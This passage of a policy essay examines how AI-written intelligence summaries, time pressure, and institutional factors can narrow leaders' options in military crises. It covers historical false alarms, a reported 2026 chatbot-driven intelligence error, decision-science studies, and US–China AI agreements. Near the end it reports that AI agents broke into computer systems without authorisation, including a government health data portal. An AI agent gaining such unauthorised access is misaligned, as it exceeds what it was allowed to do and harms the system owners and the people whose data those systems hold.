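An officer who says "I think this is an exercise" has to explain why, answer questions and perhaps contradict a superior. People can repeat a score of 80% from a screen at the next meeting without having to defend it in this way, and anyone who disagrees may seem to be disputing a measurement with only a hunch.

McDermott (2026) writes in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that leaders with few institutional limits on their power tend to choose advisers for loyalty over competence, and that these advisers seldom challenge them and may be afraid to. She expects this to matter especially with new technology, because such a leader may have nobody nearby who both understands the system and dares to explain its faults. She adds that overconfidence makes the problem worse. People find it easier to think of reasons why they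 are right than reasons why they might be wrong, and they neglect base rates.

Armed forces may also have a reason to hide doubts once they are close to acting. Slovic and Lin's earlier chapter quotes Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, who thought national cohesion might depend on keeping any debate about nuclear use from the public and from the crews who would carry out the order. The crews would then have little way of knowing that anyone had objected.

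In October 1973, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, wrote two reports arguing that Egypt's military exercise was a cover for war. His superior did not pass them on. The dissent lost in this case was a warning of attack, from an officer whose colleagues saw no danger. Suppressing dissent protects whatever an organization already believes, so it can lead the organization to miss a real attack as easily as to escalate needlessly.

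Nobody has shown that leaders in real crises give more weight to numbers than to dissenting advisers. The West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and the experts in the Carnegie exercise questioned their imaginary system at length. Leaders are likely to give a number more weight when it matches what they already fear.

### Checks that take longer than the decision allows

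On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. This account comes from the force that fired, and Ukraine and other countries have questioned Iran's explanations. If the operator did have only ten seconds, almost no check could have helped at that point.

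In their chapter, Slovic and Lin call time pressure the biggest distortion in nuclear decisions. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president who wants to launch land-based missiles before they are hit has only part of that time to decide. This limit comes largely from the policy of launching before impact. If the president would never launch on a warning alone, or if the surviving forces were enough to retaliate, the president would have much more time to wait for information.

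AI could widen the gap between producing a report and checking it. If an office writes ten reports a day with a chatbot, and each takes one person half a day to check, that person will be eight reports behind by evening. (The numbers are invented.)

In spring 2026, for example, during the war with Iran, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays a CNN investigation.

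The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* recounts that armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and that military aircraft were already in the air when officials realized the report was wrong. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned operation. It is unclear whether the analyst had noticed the mistake or what checks anyone had made before then.

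Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* argues that the official format made the error look authoritative. Readers would have struggled to see that the central claim came from a chatbot. CNN's sources also said that such errors are not uncommon in American intelligence and that pressure to work faster makes them more likely.

This is the closest that AI-written intelligence is publicly known to have come to causing a confrontation between nuclear powers, but the evidence is thin. The account rests on CNN's unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has commented. That the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The incident is also a poor example of a check that takes too long. Officials found the error once they looked, and the published accounts don't explain why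 they could not have looked when the report arrived. Everyone's assumption that somebody else had checked may have mattered more than the deadline.

### Military steps that are costly to reverse

A government can easily cancel some precautions, for example by recalling aircraft, but an army that turns back halfway through a deployment may be blocking its own roads when the enemy attacks. A leader may therefore continue because stopping has become more dangerous than it was at the start. George saw this as a difficult problem for the superpowers, because each might feel obliged to order alerts in case diplomacy failed, and the alerts could themselves make diplomacy fail.

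The mobilizations of 1914 are the standard example of escalation that was hard to interrupt. Russia's generals warned that mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt any later mobilization against Germany. A fully mobilized Russian army could still have waited behind its frontier, but Germany's war plan left much less time to wait. It depended on defeating France before Russia was ready and required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days.

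On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser thought for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser's hope rested on a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead.

Jack Levy argues that rigid military plans explain less of the escalation in the summer of 1914 than people often claim. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July although its army needed about two more weeks before it could attack, so no timetable forced that decision. The Tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. Moltke may also have been wrong that the German army could not be sent east. A general who had run its railway section later published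 a book arguing that the trains could have carried it there.

Leaders had also approved these plans, or failed to ask what was in them, long before the crisis. Under the plans, a country had much to lose by pausing, which gave generals a strong argument against it. But the Tsar's reversal shows that a leader who wanted to stop could do so, at least for a day, and the plans do not explain why so few leaders wanted to.

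Today, software that can rework movement orders in minutes might make it easier to change plans. It could also help commanders move more forces before anyone reconsiders.

### Public commitments

A leader who has publicly promised to stand firm may find it hard to retreat. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon called the domestic penalty for backing down an *audience cost*. If voters or political rivals punish a leader for an empty threat, making the threat in public helps convince the adversary that it is serious, but it also makes it harder for the leader to back down. When both sides have made public threats, both face this penalty if they retreat.

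The evidence for audience costs is mixed. In a survey experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans judged an imaginary president more harshly for threatening to use force and then backing down than for staying out. Historians and political scientists who studied real crises found much less evidence. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats that would bind them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg examined a series of great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided them.

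These results may be compatible. If leaders expect to be punished for empty threats, they will make few of them, so historians will rarely find a leader who was punished for one. A survey can describe an empty threat that a careful politician would have avoided. But its participants have no other news to think about, so the empty threat probably seems more important to them than it would in real life.

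In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, participants punished a president much less for backing down when he explained that new information had changed his mind. In the invented case, the president could cite the attaché's call as new information. That would be harder after he had announced on television that intelligence showed an attack was coming, and harder still if the next AI summary listed the neighbour's reinforcements as confirmation. Applying the finding to this case is an inference, because the experiment did not involve conflicting intelligence.

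Secrecy also makes it easier for leaders to back down. Kennedy could promise to remove the American missiles from Turkey partly because he kept the promise secret from the public.

### Signals of restraint

A government that wants to calm a crisis has to make its restraint visible, which is difficult when restraint means not doing something. In the invented case, for example, the neighbour sent no field hospital with its brigades. Software that reports new movements would not report the hospital's absence unless someone had set it to check for one.

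A message can also arrive too late. On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter suggesting that he would remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The next morning Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and the Americans had to guess which message represented his position. Kennedy replied mainly to the first. The delay helped persuade both governments to set up a hotline.

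Even if a message of de-escalation arrives in time, the other side may not believe it, because a government planning to attack has reason to send the same message. In mid-February 2022, Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base after exercises. American and NATO officials doubted it, and Russia invaded nine days after the announcement. A summary that had given Moscow's statement as much weight as satellite images of the troops would have misled its readers.

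The neighbour could show restraint more convincingly by doing something that would hamper a real attack, such as moving its ammunition away from the border. An AI system could help by watching for such moves, but someone would first have to define them as signs of restraint. An adversary that knew the definition could then stage a move to fit it.

### Three false alarms that people stopped

All of these obstacles can be overcome. In three well-known cases, people stopped a false warning of a missile attack from leading to escalation, and the evidence that the warning was wrong reached them in different ways.

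| | NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983 | Hawaii, 13 January 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A simulated Soviet attack, usually described as a training tape, appeared on live warning screens | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | An emergency worker mistook a drill for a real attack |
| Time available | Minutes before officers would have had to involve the president | Minutes to report, and perhaps a quarter of an hour before ground radar could confirm | About 20 minutes for a missile from North Korea |
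| Contrary evidence | Satellites and radars had detected no missiles | The satellites showed only five missiles, and radar later showed none | The military had detected no launch, and the drill message included the word "exercise" |
| Who could stop it | Senior officers assessing the warning | Petrov, through his report, and the commanders above him | The state agency that had sent the alert |
| How it ended | The officers checked with the warning sites directly, within about six minutes | Petrov reported a malfunction | The agency sent a correction after 38 minutes |

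During an alert in 1979, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, had independent sensors to consult. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. These steps were easy to reverse once the officers had spoken to the warning sites.

Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, had less evidence. His computer rated the warning of five missiles as highly reliable, but he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and he knew that the satellite system was new. He later said he had been only about 50% sure that the warning was false. His superiors afterwards reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

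Erin Dumbacher writes in *Foreign Affairs* that the world escaped a possible Soviet counterattack only because Petrov judged the alarm false, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* This may give him too much credit. He had no authority to launch, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch would have needed confirmation from several systems. Russia was defending its own safeguards, but if Petrov's commanders had waited for the radars, the radars would have shown nothing.

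The false missile alert in Hawaii went to the public, so the immediate danger was panic rather than retaliation. One worker had been able to send it without a second person's approval. The military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, much longer than a real missile would have taken to land. The delay was partly because the agency had no cancellation message ready.

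No one has tested whether an AI summary would have kept the contrary evidence in these cases, so any answer is an inference. In 1979, a summary based only on the warning computer's output would have reported the simulated attack as real. A summary that also drew on the sensors could have shown the conflict at once and perhaps saved some of the six minutes.

If a language model had summarized the warning in 1983, the result would probably have been worse. The summary might well have included the number of missiles and the high reliability rating. But Petrov's best argument, that nobody would begin a nuclear war with so few missiles, came from his own idea of how the Americans would fight and was not in any report. A language model could produce that argument if someone asked for reasons to doubt the warning, but it might leave it out if asked only for a summary.

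In Hawaii, the recorded drill message contained both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". A summary that kept only the second phrase would have repeated the worker's mistake. A system that flagged the contradiction might have exposed the mistake before the alert went out.

### Cases that ended well

The three alarms are a biased sample because they are famous for being false and being caught in time. If safeguards failed one time in five, three false alarms would still all end well about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Governments also keep many such incidents secret. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and there may be other incidents in which someone stopped the process later or by luck.

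George noted in 1986 that every American–Soviet confrontation, from Berlin to Cuba, had ended without fighting between the two countries' forces. He attributed this mostly to both sides' fear of nuclear war and partly to rules of prudence they had learned. McDermott warns against assuming that this success will continue, because more states and more leaders with few constraints may acquire nuclear weapons.

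Below the nuclear level, there are known cases in which nobody stopped a false alarm. The Iranian unit that shot down the Ukrainian airliner and the crew of the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, both acted on false alarms. Neither disaster led to a war. Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the *Vincennes* incident, though many Iranians believed that the attack had been deliberate.

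## Measures for keeping options open

The president in the invented case has six hours to decide, but a leader who receives a missile warning may have six minutes. Measures that governments set up in advance take little time during a crisis, but those carried out during one, such as asking a second team for its opinion, use time the leader may not have. Researchers have tested many of these measures, mostly on students, doctors or analysts working on made-up problems, with mixed results.

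### What a summary should include

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 already sets rules for what American intelligence analysts should put in a finished report, and the president's three-line summary would break them.

| What readers need | What Directive 203 asks for | What the president's summary contained |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports | A description of how good and how credible the sources are | No sources |
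| Doubt | An explanation of what is uncertain and why | "80 per cent confidence", taken from a match score |
| A rival explanation | Analysis of alternatives, especially when uncertainty is significant | No mention of an exercise |
| Dissent | Notice of significant differences in judgement, for example between agencies | No mention of the attaché or the imagery analyst |
| Base rate | No explicit rule | No base rate |

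The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is and confidence is how good the evidence is, but readers easily mistake one for the other.

Checking whether a report meets the standards is harder than writing the standards. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use a checklist based on the directive to rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but combined ratings were reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three reviewers per report. An office producing an urgent summary may not have three reviewers available. Software could check that a summary names its sources and mentions an alternative, but a person would still have to judge whether the alternative is serious.

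The wording of a base rate affects whether readers can use it. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 20 years of experiments in which people worked out a probability from a base rate and a test's error rates. About 4% got it right when the figures were percentages, and 24% when they were counts of cases. "Of 590 alerts like this one, 95 came before an attack" is therefore better than "the system is 95% accurate". But even with counts, about three-quarters of people got the answer wrong, so the summary should also give the probability, 16%.

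Agencies also teach *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from their own biases. In the best-known one, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the invented case, the moving brigades fit both an attack and an exercise, so they would not help the analyst choose. The missing field hospital would count against an attack.

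Analysis of Competing Hypotheses did poorly in two studies. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. This calculation takes seconds, but it needs several analysts who have made their own estimates.

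RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that reports that used these techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than other reports. The study compared a small number of existing reports, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had several plausible answers. But a wider range could be useful to a leader who is at risk of seeing only one option, even if the probabilities are no more accurate.

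### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* is a procedure or screen design that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to swap to lower the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its answer, and some saw it only if they asked.

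These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A president who finds the extra step annoying can tell staff to remove it, and the presidents who do this may be the ones who need the step most.

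Making a judgement first can also lead people to reject good advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, which is encouraging for use in a crisis.

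Cognitive forcing therefore suits people who trust a system too much. The West Point cadets often rejected correct AI advice, so asking them to commit even more firmly to an answer might do more harm than good.

Neither experiment measured how many options people thought of. A version designed to do so might ask advisers to write down two explanations for the troop movement, and a response to each, before they open the AI's summary. The writing would take a few minutes, and advisers would need to see some of the original reports, because people who have read only the summary cannot form an independent view. No one appears to have tested this with crisis advisers.

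### Advisers who disagree

A much older way for groups to challenge a proposal is to appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against it. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply tried to reach agreement. But, as with cognitive forcing, people liked the more effective method less. Members of groups without a devil's advocate were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

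A devil's advocate may be less useful than someone who really disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that sincere dissenters led groups to produce more original ideas than people playing the role. A dissenter can help even when wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, so the groups could find the best candidate only by sharing it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never found the best candidate, while groups whose members disagreed succeeded more often, even if nobody had preferred the right candidate at first.

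Even if the attaché in the invented case is wrong about the exercise, he could therefore help the president, because the argument might lead someone to mention the satellite pass at eight.

Leaders can also blunt real dissent by treating it as devil's advocacy. Lyndon Johnson's officials treated George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the war in Vietnam, as their in-house devil's advocate, which made it easier to listen politely and carry on as before. Israel set up a devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence service after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas's attack in October 2023 still surprised the country.

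A language model could play devil's advocate, so that no adviser has to risk their career by doing it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendation more appropriately when a language model argued against it. Using the model usually did not make the work feel much harder. But a model that wrote the original summary, or one trained on similar data, might miss the same alternatives that the summary left out.

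In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), Alexander George proposed something more demanding than a single dissenter: advisers who actually favour different policies should argue for them in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate before deciding. George set three conditions. No side should have a big advantage in expertise, information, staff or influence. Someone at the president's level has to supervise the debate and strengthen any side that is too weak. There also has to be enough time to argue.

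AI could upset the first condition. If the defence ministry has a system that drafts a detailed plan in a minute and the foreign ministry does not, the president will hear a more polished case for deploying troops than for making a telephone call. The supervisor could fix this by giving both ministries the same tools and source reports.

In his later paper on stress, George pointed out that a supervisor can list the tasks a good decision requires, such as gathering information and comparing the consequences of several options, and check whether anyone has done them. The supervisor then does not need to know whether the president is too stressed to think clearly, which is very hard to judge. This check works whether the cause of the failure is stress, rivalry between departments or a misleading summary.

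Historical evidence suggests that good procedure helps crises end better, but this evidence is open to dispute. *Decision Making During International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined 19 crises involving the United States. Crises tended to end better when officials made fewer procedural mistakes, such as failing to survey the alternatives. However, the historians whose accounts the study used already knew how each crisis had ended, which may have affected how they described the meetings. Officials may also have had more time to follow a good procedure in easier crises.

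Kennedy's advisers had six days for this kind of argument in October 1962. The president in the hypothetical case could spend half an hour on it, but an officer with ten seconds would have no time for it.

### Preparing options in advance

Officials can do much of the thinking before they are short of time, as Keeney, Gregory and Slovic (2025) propose in *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises*. One reason to do so is that people can overlook objectives that matter to them. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list. The participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as their own, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert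 and Keeney, 2015) found that reminding people of their objectives helped them think of more and better options.

A president thinking only about the river crossings may forget another goal, such as not frightening the neighbour. If a list of goals written months earlier included that one, advisers would be more likely to suggest a telephone call.

The way a prepared list of options presents restraint also affects what people choose. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe research in which many people chose not to launch nuclear weapons when the list included that option. When it didn't, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. Slovic and his co-authors recommend putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, in the same format, together with non-nuclear responses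 and ways to signal de-escalation. They also want leaders to practise weighing the consequences beforehand.

This would take a leader only a few seconds during a crisis. But the experiments involved ordinary citizens, and in the study of moral dilemmas, people rarely chose an added compromise when human safety was at stake. An option to verify also requires preparation. Somebody must have worked out in advance whom to call, what to ask and how long the army can wait for an answer. Otherwise, the president will see a detailed plan of attack but no plan for verification.

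Preparation can also narrow the options. Hermann expected officials with a plan to use it almost by reflex, and in 1914 Moltke insisted that his plan could not be changed. Planners could reduce this danger by preparing for several explanations of the same warning and writing down what evidence would make each plan unsuitable. They could also plan how to reverse each step, so a president who sends two divisions forward has an order ready to bring them back.

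### A named person who can stop the process

To help prevent mistakes like the one over the Chinese ship, an organization could require one named person to check AI-written reports against their sources. That person could withhold a report or pause the operation until the check is done. Otherwise, restraint may depend on one officer's instinct, as it did with Leonard Perroots in 1983.

The person with authority to order a pause needs to know how long it can last. In the invented case, the army had time to wait for the next satellite pass. The president should also be able to overrule the pause, since delay during a real attack could lead to deaths. Researchers do not appear to have tested this kind of authority in realistic crisis decisions, so the argument for it is based mainly on incidents in which no one had it.

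Adding a second person is a common alternative. After the false missile alert of 2018, Hawaii began to require two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message. A second person can catch a slip like the one in Hawaii but may trust the software just as much as the first person does. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions from the automated system and to miss events it failed to report.

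People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed events that the system did not report. The missed events are more worrying for a leader's options. Training may teach advisers to question the information they see without helping them notice when something is missing.

Exercises can give crisis staff direct experience of an AI's mistakes. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested such training on 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the decision aid fail a few times in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. An exercise for crisis staff could also leave the best option out of the AI's list to see whether anyone thinks of it. But if every exercise includes such a trap, staff may learn to distrust a system that is usually right.

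An independent source lets the person who can stop the process check the information they are given. A second team could work from the original reports, without seeing the first summary, and include people who know the other government. Agahi points out that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. A second team needs staff all year round, but it can save time during a crisis if it works alongside the first.

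### Hotlines and their record

Even with a perfect summary, the president can only guess what the neighbour intends. A direct line between governments lets one side ask what the other intends, or explain a military movement before the other misreads it.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis carried written messages. Its first serious test came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the two governments exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviets that American carrier aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

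Indian and Pakistani military commanders agreed by telephone on 10 May 2025 to stop firing. The line between them had existed throughout the four days of fighting. It did not prevent the fighting, but it helped the two governments end it once they wanted to.

A hotline also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse to talk because it wants to show anger or because its officials have not yet agreed on what to say, and an attacker may answer but lie.

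### The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China began discussing a similar line for AI well before agreeing to create one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to 2024 talks in Switzerland with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. Interest revived in 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals.

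In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. They published nearly identical accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

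Neither text defined an incident or named the officials who would answer. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Australia, an Australian government health data portal. Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for the work.

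The channel could help stop escalation in such a case. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A prompt message from the country where the agents came from would give the other side an innocent explanation, though its officials would still have to decide whether to believe it.

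A government that receives a misleading summary, however, usually does not know that anything has gone wrong, so the president in the invented case would have no reason to report an AI incident. Ordinary military contacts would help more, and the two countries have been rebuilding those as well. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

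Progress on the AI channel has also been slow. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the September talks on AI as part of the two governments' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A channel run by economic officials might not reach military commanders quickly in an emergency unless the two governments add a military contact. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next talks would take place on 27 November, but it is not publicly clear whether they did or whether the channel is working.

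### Human control and a choice of alternatives

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official wording covers only that decision, so it would allow AI to detect missiles, assess the warning and draft the president's options. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

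Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI stays under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

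| Statement | What it covers | Form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts of the meeting | How far AI can shape the warning and the options |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions involving AI, in Bessent's account | Bessent's spoken account; no written statement includes the agreement | Which actions count as major, and how much human involvement is enough |

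The Czech site Centrum.cz asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained this or said how anyone would check that the other was complying with the agreement.

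Even a strict version of this promise would not guarantee that a leader had alternatives. The president in the invented case makes the final decision and personally gives the order, but has read about only one response. A commander in Talbert's triage trap also fully controls whether to approve the one target the software has left on the screen. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. Such limits would settle who decides, but governments would need separate rules about what that person must see before deciding.

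A government could, for example, require someone to present the leader with at least one other explanation of events, one response that does not involve force, and a list of what the software left out before the leader decides. It could then check its records to see whether officials had followed the rule. A foreign government would find this almost impossible to check, because it would need to read the other side's secret briefings. Two rivals could still rehearse the procedure together on an invented crisis without showing each other any real intelligence.
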